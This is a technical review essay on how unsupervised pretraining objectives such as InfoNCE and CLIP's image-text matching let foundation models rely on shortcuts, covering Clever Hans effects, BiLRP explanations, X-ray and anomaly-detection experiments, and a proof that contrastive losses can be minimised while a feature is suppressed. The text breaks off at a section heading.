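# Re-examining unsupervised pretraining to make foundation models reliable: proposals and unresolved questions

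## Unsupervised pretraining, shortcuts and the call to re-examine the method

A foundation model is a neural network that developers train once, on broad data, and then adapt to many uses. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is incomplete by itself and serves as the common base for other models. Their examples include BERT and GPT-3, which process text, and CLIP, which relates images to text.

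The first stage is pretraining, most of which is unsupervised. Developers take the training signal from the data itself, without task labels such as a radiologist's notes on which scans show pneumonia. For example, they hide a word and train the network to restore it, or they train the network to match images from the web with their captions. They do this mainly because labels are expensive and unlabelled data is plentiful. Training adjusts the network's parameters step by step to lower a single number, the loss. The training objective is the rule that defines the loss.

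Pretraining produces an encoder, a network that turns an input into a list of numbers called the input's representation. A hospital that wants to detect pneumonia, an example of a downstream task, can run a few hundred labelled scans through a finished encoder and train a small classifier on their representations. It can also fine-tune the encoder, which means training it further on the labelled scans. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), a paper on contrastive losses, presents these two routes as the standard pipeline. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on representations from a frozen encoder, and researchers use such probes to test what information is easy to read from a representation.

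Reusing an encoder also spreads its flaws. Let *f* be the encoder and *c* any classifier on top of it. If *f* gives two different inputs the same representation, so that *f*(*x*₁) = *f*(*x*₂), then *c*(*f*(*x*₁)) = *c*(*f*(*x*₂)), and no choice of *c* can tell the inputs apart. Every task that depends on the difference fails, and more labelled data will not help while the encoder stays frozen. Fine-tuning can in principle restore the distinction, but it has to do so from the labelled set, whose small size was the reason for using a foundation model. A milder flaw is for the encoder to give great weight to something irrelevant. The classifier can then still learn the right answer, but a wrong one is easier to learn. Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2021 that adapted models inherit the defects of their foundation, and that almost all leading language systems of the time descended from a handful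 of models. Defects can also pass through several rounds of adaptation. PubMedCLIP, for instance, is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on captioned radiology images, so a diagnostic classifier built on it is two steps removed from the original training run.

### Four pretraining objectives

Contrastive learning starts by making two altered copies, called views, of each image. For a photograph of a dog, it might crop the photograph twice at random and shift the colours a little each time. Each random change is called an augmentation. The encoder is then trained to make the representations of the two views similar to each other and different from those of other photographs. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, one of the best-known versions of this method.

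The usual loss has the name InfoNCE and goes back to van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, define it, in slightly different notation, as

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -\mathbb{E}[\log p], \qquad p = \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + e^{s_1/\tau} + \cdots + e^{s_m/\tau}}$$

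Here $x$ and $x^+$ are two views of the same input, and $x_1^-$ to $x_m^-$ are views of $m$ other inputs, called negatives. The similarity $s_+$ is the dot product of $f(x)$ and $f(x^+)$, and $s_i$ is the dot product of $f(x)$ and $f(x_i^-)$. Because the encoder $f$ outputs vectors of length one, each similarity equals the cosine of the angle between the two representations, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The temperature $\tau > 0$ sets how strongly the exponential magnifies differences in similarity, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws of inputs and augmentations.

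The fraction $p$ is a probability from a multiple-choice question in which the model must pick the true partner of $x$ from $m+1$ candidates. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true partner. Suppose the true partner has similarity 0.9 and there is a single negative with similarity 0.5. At a temperature of 1, the true partner gets a probability of about 0.60 and the loss is 0.51. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02.

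An encoder that gave every image the same representation would do no better than chance, with a loss of $\log(m+1)$. With SimCLR's largest batches, which supply 16,382 negatives for each pair, this is about 9.7. The negatives therefore give this trivial solution a high loss, but they don't determine which features the encoder uses to pick the partner. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that $\log(m+1) - \mathcal{L}$ is a lower bound on the mutual information between the two sides of a pair, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Anything the two views share, whether a dog or a trace left by the camera, can contribute to that mutual information.

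Image-text matching is contrastive learning with a caption in place of the second view. For CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained one encoder for images and another for text. A batch of *N* pairs has *N*² possible pairings, and training raises the similarity of the *N* real ones and lowers that of the rest. The loss is InfoNCE averaged over two directions, picking the caption for each image and the image for each caption. With batches of 32,768 pairs, each image is compared with 32,767 wrong captions. Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but switched to matching because it needed far less computation. They use the term "natural language supervision" and note that earlier researchers had described similar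 methods as anything from unsupervised to supervised. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, count CLIP as unsupervised because its training uses no task-specific labels.

Contrastive learning is a type of joint embedding, a family of methods that compare or predict representations of views without reconstructing the raw input. The family also includes non-contrastive methods, which use no negatives. In the dog example, a non-contrastive method trains a small extra network, the predictor, to predict the representation of one crop from that of the other. Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, write the core of the objective as $\mathbb{E}[\ell(g(f(x)), f(y))]$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two views, $f$ is the encoder, $g$ is the predictor and $\ell$ measures the distance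 between prediction and target. Without further measures, the encoder can reduce the loss to zero by mapping every input to the same point, which researchers call collapse.

There are two common kinds of remedy for collapse. One adds a penalty that keeps the features varied or uncorrelated. The other treats the two branches unequally, either by holding the target fixed while the encoder updates (a "stop-gradient") or by taking the target from a slowly moving average of past encoders. Ponce and colleagues proved that these unequal schemes do not in general minimise the objective they derive from, although they do in general avoid collapse if they converge. So for some widely used models it is unclear which quantity training lowers. Avoiding collapse is also a weak requirement, since an encoder that recorded only the average colour of each photograph would meet it.

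Reconstruction methods train a network to recover the raw input. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, cut an image into square patches, remove 75 per cent of them at random and pass only the rest through the encoder. A second network, the decoder, fills in the missing patches, and the loss is the mean squared difference between its pixels and the true ones. After pretraining they discard the decoder. They remove a high proportion of patches because neighbouring patches resemble each other, so a network can fill a small gap by extending lines and textures. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, linear-probe accuracy ranged from 54.6 to 73.5 per cent depending on how much of the image they hid. Collapse is not a danger with this method because, as Balestriero and LeCun (2025) point out in *LeJEPA*, the decoder needs a representation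 that carries information about the input.

GPT models are trained by next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Given "The dog chased the", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the next token is "cat", the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to "cat". The loss for a whole text is the average of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$ over all positions $t$, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. BERT is trained on a similar objective, in which words in the middle of a sentence are hidden and the network predicts them from the text on both sides.

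### Shortcuts, the Clever Hans effect and feature suppression

None of these formulas accounts for what a later user will care about. A network can lower the value of any of them by using whatever regularities it finds in the data, some of which are accidents of data collection.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned location rather than shape. Location was a shortcut, meaning a feature that helps on the training data but fails when conditions change. Shortcuts can also arise without labels. Chen and colleagues noticed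 that two crops of one photograph usually share a colour distribution, and that a colour histogram alone is enough to tell photographs apart. An encoder can therefore solve the contrastive task using colour, so SimCLR randomly distorts colours to prevent this.

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to solve sums, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was following slight cues in the questioner's posture. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts. A machine learning model shows the Clever Hans effect when it reaches a correct output by relying on an irrelevant feature. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard case, an image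 classifier that recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag.

Feature suppression happens when an encoder leaves out a feature of its input. For example, a contrastive encoder can satisfy its objective without representing shape if colour already separates every image from every other. Robinson and colleagues define an encoder as suppressing a feature if the distribution of its representations is the same for every value of that feature. If shape is suppressed, it is impossible to tell from an image's representation whether the shape was a square or a circle. At the other extreme, an encoder distinguishes a feature if inputs with different values of that feature always have representations in separate regions. Real encoders mostly fall between these extremes.

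The horse photographs show how shortcuts, the Clever Hans effect and suppression differ. The copyright tag is the shortcut, a feature of the data. The Clever Hans effect occurs when the classifier correctly outputs "horse" because of the tag. Suppression occurs when the encoder represents the tag but nothing about the horse. A classifier may use only the tag even when the encoder represents both. Retraining the classifier on untagged photographs then fixes the problem, but it cannot recover information about the horse that the encoder has suppressed. Suppression can also occur without an artefact like the tag, since a feature such as colour may be useful for one task and useless for the next.

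### Why test accuracy misses all three

Researchers usually check a model by splitting their data at random, training on one part and measuring accuracy on the other. Both parts come from the same source, so they contain the same accidental patterns. Geirhos and colleagues list three rules that solve their star-and-moon problem: judging by shape, judging by location, and counting white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller. Test pictures from the same source cannot distinguish these rules. The same is true of any rules that agree on every input from a source, however large the test set is. Cross-validation doesn't solve this problem, because it repeats the split several times on the same data.

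The score can mislead even when the tag doesn't match the label perfectly. Suppose half the photographs in a collection show horses, and the tag appears on 95 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. A classifier that relies only on the tag will average 95 per cent on random test splits. On an equally balanced set from an agency that prints no tags, it will classify every photograph as not a horse and score 50 per cent.

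Accuracy also measures only whether answers are correct, so each case of the Clever Hans effect counts as a success. A linear probe can miss suppression because it tests only the label that the researcher chose, not features that this label doesn't need. Even for the chosen label, a probe can use a correlated feature in place of the missing one. The pretraining loss is no more reliable as a guide. When Chen and colleagues used only one kind of augmentation at a time, the network could identify matching views almost perfectly but still learned poor representations.

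In addition, one group develops a foundation model and another adapts it. The developers who evaluate the encoder do not know all its later uses, and the hospital that adapts it rarely knows what the encoder learned to rely on.

Changing the conditions exposes these failures, and Pfungst did this by choosing questioners who did not know the sum. The drawback is that someone has to guess what to change. Explanation methods, which trace an output back to the parts of the input that produced it, can also reveal them. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these methods need neither a specific hypothesis nor a downstream task.

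### The call of March 2025

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) report in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* that these effects are widespread in unsupervised image models. The final version of the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2025. Grégoire Montavon, one of its two corresponding authors, called it "essential to re-examine the unsupervised learning paradigm" on which foundation models rest, so that the models are reliable and do not pass Clever Hans effects on to the supervised models that others build from them. His comment appears in *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a text from the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD), which also describes CLIP and similar models as a "single point of failure".

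Developers can address a flaw in each downstream model or in the foundation model itself. In their preprint, Kauffmann and colleagues want developers to address it in the foundation model, when they build it. Developers have to repeat a downstream repair for every new task. A known flaw can also persist for a long time, because new versions appear only at intervals and retraining is expensive. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these flaws arise less from the data than from inductive biases, the preferences for some solutions over others that come from the model and the training method. If they are right, more data of the same kind will not cure the problem. A new training objective may change little, however, if the data is mostly to blame.

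The call to re-examine unsupervised pretraining includes no replacement for InfoNCE or any other loss. Kauffmann and colleagues did not change the original training in the repairs they tested, but removed some internal features from a finished model or blurred its input. Klaus-Robert Müller, the other corresponding author, emphasized explanation methods as the way to find and fix such flaws. The experiments cover only images, though Kauffmann and colleagues expect the analysis to extend to language models.

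Researchers who accept the problem disagree about where to intervene. Some would change the pretraining objective. Others would add a signal about what matters, such as labels for a few examples. A third group would change the data and augmentations so that shortcuts no longer work, and a fourth would leave pretraining alone and correct the model afterwards.

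## The case against the training method: what explanation methods found in image models

The argument that the training method itself is at fault rests largely on experiments by Kauffmann and colleagues. They looked for irrelevant features that four pretrained image encoders and several anomaly detectors relied on, and measured how far accuracy fell once those features stopped being informative. All figures from their study come from the 2024 preprint.

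Most explanation methods start from a classifier's output, such as "pneumonia". An encoder has no such output, but it does make some pairs of images similar and others dissimilar, and later classifiers build on those similarities. For the linear classifier in the X-ray experiment, the link is exact:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \langle \Phi(x), \Phi(x_i) \rangle + \theta$$

Here $\Phi$ is the encoder, $x_i$ are the training scans, $\alpha_i$ are weights learned from their labels and $\theta$ is a constant. The angle brackets denote the dot product. The model diagnoses a new scan by its similarity to the training scans. If two scans are similar mainly because both have writing on them, the diagnosis also depends on the writing.

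### How BiLRP explains a similarity

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, introduced BiLRP, which splits the similarity of two images into contributions from pairs of features, one from each image. For a linear encoder $\Phi(x) = Wx$, this takes only a line of algebra:

$$y = \langle Wx, Wx' \rangle = \sum_{i,i'} \langle W_{:,i}, W_{:,i'} \rangle \, x_i x'_{i'}$$

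where $x_i$ is feature $i$ of the first image, $x'_{i'}$ is feature $i'$ of the second, and $W_{:,i}$ is column $i$ of the matrix $W$. Suppose an encoder outputs a single number, three times the amount of text plus the amount of truck, and two photographs each contain one unit of both. Each photograph gets a 4, so their similarity is 16. The text–text pair contributes 9 of this, the two mixed pairs contribute 3 each, and the truck–truck pair contributes 1. The encoder is right that the photographs are similar, but mostly because of the text.

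Deep networks are not linear, so BiLRP works backwards one layer at a time. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with one output of a network and shares it out among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. LRP repeats this until it reaches the pixels. BiLRP shares out relevance between pairs of neurons instead. If $R_{kk'}$ is the relevance of neuron $k$ in the first image together with neuron $k'$ in the second, the pairs in the layer below receive

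$$R_{jj'} = \sum_{k,k'} s_{jk}\, s_{j'k'}\, R_{kk'}, \qquad s_{jk} = \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_i z_{ik}}$$

where $z_{jk}$ is what neuron $j$ contributes to neuron $k$, roughly its activation times the connecting weight, and $s_{jk}$ is that contribution as a share of everything neuron $k$ receives. The share $s_{j'k'}$ is worked out in the same way for the second image. A pair of pixels gets a high score only if both are active and they jointly drive neurons that matter to the similarity.

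Applying this rule directly would be far too slow. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so two such images have about 2.5 billion pairs, and the hidden layers have the same problem. Eberle and colleagues proved that ordinary LRP explanations can be combined to give the same result:

$$\text{BiLRP}(y) = \sum_k \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

The method computes an ordinary LRP heat map for each number $\Phi_k$ in the representation and each image. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one map by every entry of the other, and the sum runs over all $k$. Kauffmann and colleagues then pooled the pixels into patches, dropped contributions close to zero and drew the rest as lines connecting the two images.

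For networks of rectifier units without bias terms, the contributions add up exactly to the similarity score. This does not show that erasing a highlighted patch would change the score by the amount shown. Eberle and colleagues also trained a network to copy a hand-written similarity function, for which they knew the right explanation, and BiLRP explained it better than a simpler method based on gradients.

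### Chest X-rays

Kauffmann and colleagues simulated a hospital early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when positive scans were scarce. They combined 2,597 older scans without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 scans (342 positive and 193 negative) from a public collection on GitHub. They then trained a linear classifier on representations from PubMedCLIP, the version of CLIP adapted to radiology. The classifier's class-balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative scans, was 88.6 per cent on new patients.

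The classifier got every NIH test scan right, but on the GitHub scans its balanced accuracy was 75.2 per cent and it labelled 40 per cent of the negative scans as positive. For pairs of COVID-positive scans, BiLRP attributed the similarity to text-like annotations that appeared on both. Heat maps of the classifier suggested how such annotations led to errors. NIH scans tend to have a marking in the upper right corner, which the classifier used as evidence against COVID-19. Negative scans from GitHub have different markings, so it often labelled them positive.

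The 40 per cent figure comes from only 25 negative GitHub scans, 10 of which the classifier got wrong, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 21 to 61 per cent. The classifier made no errors on 45 negative NIH scans, so the gap between the sources is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

The cause of the gap is harder to identify, because the source of a training scan was almost enough to predict its label. All 272 positive training scans came from GitHub, and 2,552 of the 2,720 negative ones came from the NIH. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained supervised networks on scans from nearly the same two sources. These networks lost half of their predictive performance on scans from other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues then took the markers that show left and right on each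 scan and swapped them between positive and negative scans. The predicted odds of COVID-19 changed with the marker, and by more than they did after swapping random patches of the same size.

Supervised training therefore produces the same kind of shortcut on data like this. Shortcuts also depend on how people assemble the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast reveal the label in COVIDx, which computer scientists compiled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

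The X-ray experiment by Kauffmann and colleagues suggests that an encoder can make annotations on the images prominent before anyone adds a COVID-19 label, and that a classifier can then use them. Because the experiment had no supervised baseline, it can't show that unsupervised training is more prone to this than supervised training.

### Trucks, fish and people holding fish

For the tests on ordinary photographs, Kauffmann and colleagues did include a supervised baseline, an encoder trained on ImageNet's labels, which they compared with CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. Barlow Twins, like SimCLR, trains an encoder to produce similar features for two views of an image, but it avoids collapse by keeping features uncorrelated instead of using negatives. All four encoders were versions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The researchers trained two linear classifiers on each encoder,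 one for 8 ImageNet classes of truck and one for 16 ImageNet classes of fish.

BiLRP showed that CLIP represented two photographs of garbage trucks as similar because of a text logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins did so because of the truck. For photographs of people holding fish, all three unsupervised encoders responded to the person and barely to the fish. CLIP responded to faces, and the other two responded to bodies.

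The researchers then made these clues uninformative. They added the logo to every truck test image, so that it no longer indicated a garbage truck. For the fish, they kept only images where an object detector had found a person, and reweighted the classes so that a person's presence no longer indicated particular species. The table gives accuracy in per cent, including accuracy on fish images without people, which is reported in the supplement.

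| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, with people | Fish, without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points and that of the other encoders by less than one point each. With 400 test images, 4.5 points is only 18 extra errors, but about 55 per cent of CLIP's errors on the altered images were trucks misclassified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15 per cent for the other encoders. Only the logo had changed, so this is the study's clearest evidence that an encoder's reliance on an artefact causes errors.

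The fish results are weaker. On the images with people, Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points, SimCLR 3.6 and CLIP 2.7, but the supervised encoder also lost 2.0. On the images without people, all four encoders scored below their original accuracy, and the supervised encoder lost 4.3 points. Only Barlow Twins did clearly worse with people than without them. The two subsets together make up the full test set, so an encoder could not score below its overall accuracy on both unless the weighting of the classes had changed. Some of the drop is therefore probably due to a different mix of easy and hard species.

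The errors give some support to the original explanation. When people were present, more than 70 per cent of the errors by SimCLR and Barlow Twins involved assigning a fish to one of the six species most often photographed with people. The share was 55.4 per cent for the supervised encoder.

The comparison also favored the supervised baseline. ImageNet's labels include these same trucks and fish, so pretraining had already taught the baseline to tell them apart. Its better results show that labels help when they match the later task, but they are little evidence of how a supervised encoder would do on a task whose labels it had never seen.

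### Anomaly detectors that miss defects in cleaner images

Anomaly detection is an older use of unsupervised learning. A detector learns from normal examples, scores how unusual each new input is, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Kauffmann and colleagues used MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of industrial products with and without defects. Their simplest detector, D2Neighbors, has no learned encoder. Its score is approximately the squared pixel-by-pixel distance from the input to the most similar defect-free training images.

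To see which kinds of detail drove the score, they converted each image into wave patterns of different frequencies and back again. This leaves the detector's output unchanged but lets them split each squared distance by frequency:

$$\|x - u\|^2 = \sum_k \left( v_k^\top (x - u) \right)^2$$

where $u$ is a training image and the $v_k$ are the wave patterns. Low frequencies describe smooth shading, and high frequencies describe fine grain. The real defects appeared mostly at middle frequencies. But some of the score came from harmless high-frequency detail, such as wood grain or the hairs of a toothbrush.

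The D2Neighbors detector had learned from images shrunk by a crude method that leaves them grainy. Switching to a method with antialiasing, which smooths the grain away, improved the images but raised the share of defective products the detector missed from 4 to 26 per cent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects found, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. For wood it fell from 0.93 to 0.67, while for pills it hardly changed. PatchCore is a stronger detector that compares image patches using the features of a pretrained network. Its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.85, mostly because of a drop on toothbrushes.

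These averages cover only the 5 of 15 product categories that the researchers chose because D2Neighbors initially scored well on them. Keeping the threshold fixed may also explain part of the fall. Smoothing lowers the score of every image, normal or defective, so a lower threshold might catch some of the missed defects again.

*Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a defective item scores higher than a sound one. When imaging conditions really changed, PatchCore's average AUROC over three product categories fell from 0.87 to 0.61. In one category it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing. Adding more normal images left the average at 0.61. So PatchCore is fragile to more than simulated resizing, although these results don't show that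 high frequencies are the cause.

The claim that the method matters more than the data goes back to earlier work on such detectors. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) compared three types, which estimate the density of normal data, reconstruct their input, or measure distance from a centre in feature space. Their Clever Hans score is a detector's accuracy minus the agreement between its heat map and the true defect. On toothbrushes, the feature-space detector had an accuracy of 96.4 out of 100 but an agreement of only about 20, which gave a score of 76. The categories with the worst scores differed between detectors even though the data was the same, which suggested that the detectors' structure caused the problem.

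They also derived a reason for the density-based detector's behavior. In spaces with many dimensions, the distances from an input to all the training images become nearly equal, so the score reduces to approximately $\|x - \bar{x}\|^2$ plus a constant, where $\bar{x}$ is the average training image. Any departure from the average therefore raises the anomaly score, including normal stripes in wood. More training images do not fix this, because the weakness lies in the distance formula.

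This is a good argument about that type of detector, but it doesn't automatically apply to foundation models. D2Neighbors compares raw pixels, whereas a contrastive encoder learns which features to compare.

### How far to trust the explanations

An experiment in *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) raises doubts about the heat maps themselves. The team trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same data. In the first, a watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third there was none. The network trained on the first version relied on the watermark, since its AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on data where the watermark no longer predicted the animal.

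A useful heat map should highlight the watermark much more for that network than for the others. Clark and colleagues tried five explanation methods, including two variants of LRP with the settings that had revealed the copyright tag in the horse photographs. All five gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever data the network was trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in importance, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2 to 3 per cent. The methods mostly highlighted bright, sharp structures.

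Clark and colleagues did not test BiLRP, but it is built from LRP maps and could share the weakness. This is a particular concern for the X-ray explanation, because writing on a scan is often bright and sharp-edged, and Kauffmann and colleagues report no test of PubMedCLIP with the annotations erased or swapped. The evidence for the truck result is much stronger. For the same pair of photographs, BiLRP highlighted the logo for CLIP but the truck for SimCLR and Barlow Twins, whereas a method that only tracked brightness would have highlighted the same area for all three. Adding the logo then produced the predicted errors, a result that does not depend on a heat map.

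In an earlier, independent study, *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) digitally painted over the printed text in web images and measured how well the images still matched their captions. CLIP's average similarity score fell from 0.336 to 0.297, but only to 0.326 when they painted over randomly chosen areas instead. The version of CLIP they tested used a vision transformer, a newer type of network than ResNet-50, so CLIP's sensitivity to text is not limited to the version that Kauffmann and colleagues tested.

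Other researchers have extended the explanation methods without repeating the original experiments. Vasileiou and Eberle applied BiLRP to text encoders in 2024, according to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025). *HiLRP* (2026) adapts LRP to vision transformers and traces the similarity between an image and its mirror image back to pixels, again without labels. Researchers could use it to check whether newer self-supervised encoders also respond to people more than to fish.

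### Is the objective or the data to blame?

Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training method mainly because different encoders relied on different features of the same photographs. They attribute the differences to each encoder's training task. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match random crops, and a person in the middle of a photograph appears in many of them, while a logo in the corner often gets cut off. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and logos, names and faces help identify the right caption.

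Comparing CLIP with the other two cannot separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, because CLIP learned from captioned web images, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned from ImageNet photographs without captions. Lin and colleagues separated the two by keeping CLIP's loss fixed and changing the data. In LAION-2B, a widely used set of two billion image-caption pairs, they found that more than half of the images contain text. About 30 per cent of caption words also appear in the accompanying image, counting near matches.

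Among CLIP models trained on different subsets of three million image-caption pairs, those that saw only images with text were the best at spotting text and the worst at recognising objects. A ResNet-50 version reached 7.1 per cent accuracy on ImageNet without further training, compared with 20.4 per cent for a random subset and 22.8 per cent for images without text. A larger model was trained on 100 million pairs that excluded images with detectable text. Its average similarity between a picture of a printed word and the word itself was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. This comparison is less controlled, because the filtered set was a quarter of the size of CLIP's and the new model was also less accurate on ImageNet.

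CLIP's reliance on text depends heavily on captions that repeat what is printed in the image. The loss still matters, because it rewards a model for using that text and doesn't favour the object. But developers can greatly reduce this particular shortcut without changing the loss.

The fish images are stronger evidence that the training objective is at fault. SimCLR, Barlow Twins and the supervised encoder were all trained on ImageNet photographs, yet only the supervised one focused on the fish. But it also had labels for those species, so the comparison shows more about the value of a relevant training signal than about which unsupervised objective would work better.

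A broader comparison also points to the objective, though less directly. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) tests whether vision models with similar representations on one dataset also have them on others. Across 64 models, the training objective was a major factor in this consistency, while architecture and model size mattered less. The effects of objective and data are hard to separate here too, because only image-text models had the largest training sets and none of those models had trained on ImageNet. Two models can also have similar representations on every dataset while relying on the same shortcut.

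A new objective would also face the problem that a flaw for one task can be useful for another. Lin and colleagues pretrained BLIP, another image-text model, on images with and without text. The version that saw text did better on questions that require reading (19.1 against 13.7 per cent) but worse on ordinary questions about images (68.9 against 71.2 per cent). Kauffmann and colleagues likewise accept that detecting people is useful for many tasks. They object that the encoders represent the fish in the fish photographs too weakly, which pushes a classifier towards the people.

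Kauffmann and colleagues diagnose a fault in the objective but do not propose a new objective. They also did not test their explanation directly, which they could have done by retraining SimCLR with different crops or comparing two objectives on identical data. The explanation is still plausible, and it has some mathematical support. Robinson and colleagues proved that a contrastive encoder can reach the lowest possible loss while suppressing a feature.

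## Why a contrastive objective can be minimised while content is ignored

The proof starts by splitting the InfoNCE loss into two terms. The loss grows roughly like $\log m$ as the number of negatives $m$ rises, so Robinson and colleagues subtract $\log m$ and let $m$ go to infinity. Leaving out a constant, the result is

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^2}_{\text{alignment}} \; + \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x}\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}}_{\text{spread}}$$

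Here $x$ and $x^+$ are two views of one image, and $x^-$ is a view of an image chosen at random. The alignment term is zero when both views of every image have the same representation. The spread term is large when unrelated images have similar representations. All representations have length one, so they lie on a sphere. Wang and Isola proved in 2020 that the spread term is lowest when the representations cover this sphere evenly.

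Neither term refers to what the images show. An encoder could assign every photograph its own random point on the sphere and send all views of the photograph to that point. It would minimise both terms and be useless for almost any later task. The loss doesn't rule out such an encoder, though training is unlikely to find it because of the inductive biases of the network and the training method.

### A minimum that ignores a feature

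Robinson and colleagues model an image as generated from independent features such as shape and colour. They write $x = g(z^1, \ldots, z^n)$, where $g$ maps different sets of features to different images. An encoder suppresses feature $j$ if its outputs have the same distribution for every value of $z^j$, and distinguishes $j$ if different values of $z^j$ never give the same output.

Proposition 1 of Robinson and colleagues assumes that every feature is uniformly distributed on a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's output. Then, for any feature $j$, some encoder that suppresses $j$ and some encoder that distinguishes it both reach the lowest possible loss. They prove this by constructing the encoders. Let $f_k$ output $z^k$, the value of feature $k$, for every view of an image. The outputs for two views of the same image are then identical, so the alignment term is zero, and the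 outputs cover the sphere evenly, so the spread term is as low as possible. The encoder $f_j$ distinguishes feature $j$, and any other $f_k$ suppresses it because $z^k$ is independent of $z^j$.

As an example, take pictures of a coloured arrow. The hue is an angle $\alpha$ on the colour wheel, the arrow points in a direction $\beta$, and both angles are uniform and independent. The augmentations add a little noise that changes neither. The encoder outputs two numbers, which form a point on a circle. One encoder outputs $(\cos\alpha, \sin\alpha)$ and ignores the direction, and another outputs $(\cos\beta, \sin\beta)$ and ignores the hue. For two random pictures, the similarity is the cosine of the difference between their hues in the first case and between their directions in the second. Both differences are uniform, so the two losses are equal. At a temperature of 0.5, the two-term loss takes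 these values:

| What the encoder records | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing (every picture gets the same point) | 2.00 |
| Which half of the colour wheel the hue is in | 1.33 |
| Which eighth of the colour wheel the hue is in | 0.82 |
| The exact hue | 0.82 |
| The exact direction | 0.82 |
| Only the sum of the two angles | 0.82 |

The last encoder suppresses both hue and direction, because its outputs cover the circle evenly for any given hue and for any given direction. The third row shows that eight equally spaced points, or three bits of information, are enough to bring the loss within 0.0001 of its minimum.

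The example depends on the output being small enough for a single feature to fill. If the encoder outputs four numbers instead of two, recording both angles gives a loss of 0.47, while recording only the hue, on a circle, still gives 0.82, so recording more lowers the loss. In principle, a function could reach the minimum from the hue alone by scattering neighbouring hues all over the larger sphere, but a trained network is unlikely to learn such a function.

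Proposition 1 also assumes unlimited negatives and independent features, whereas fish and the people holding them tend to appear together. It requires augmentations that sometimes leave an image unchanged and never make two different images identical. The minimum is over all functions, including ones that no real network would learn, so the result only shows what is possible at the optimum. Suppression does not necessarily mean that training stopped too early, but the proposition does not predict that a given training run will end in it.

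### Hard negatives and the features they remove

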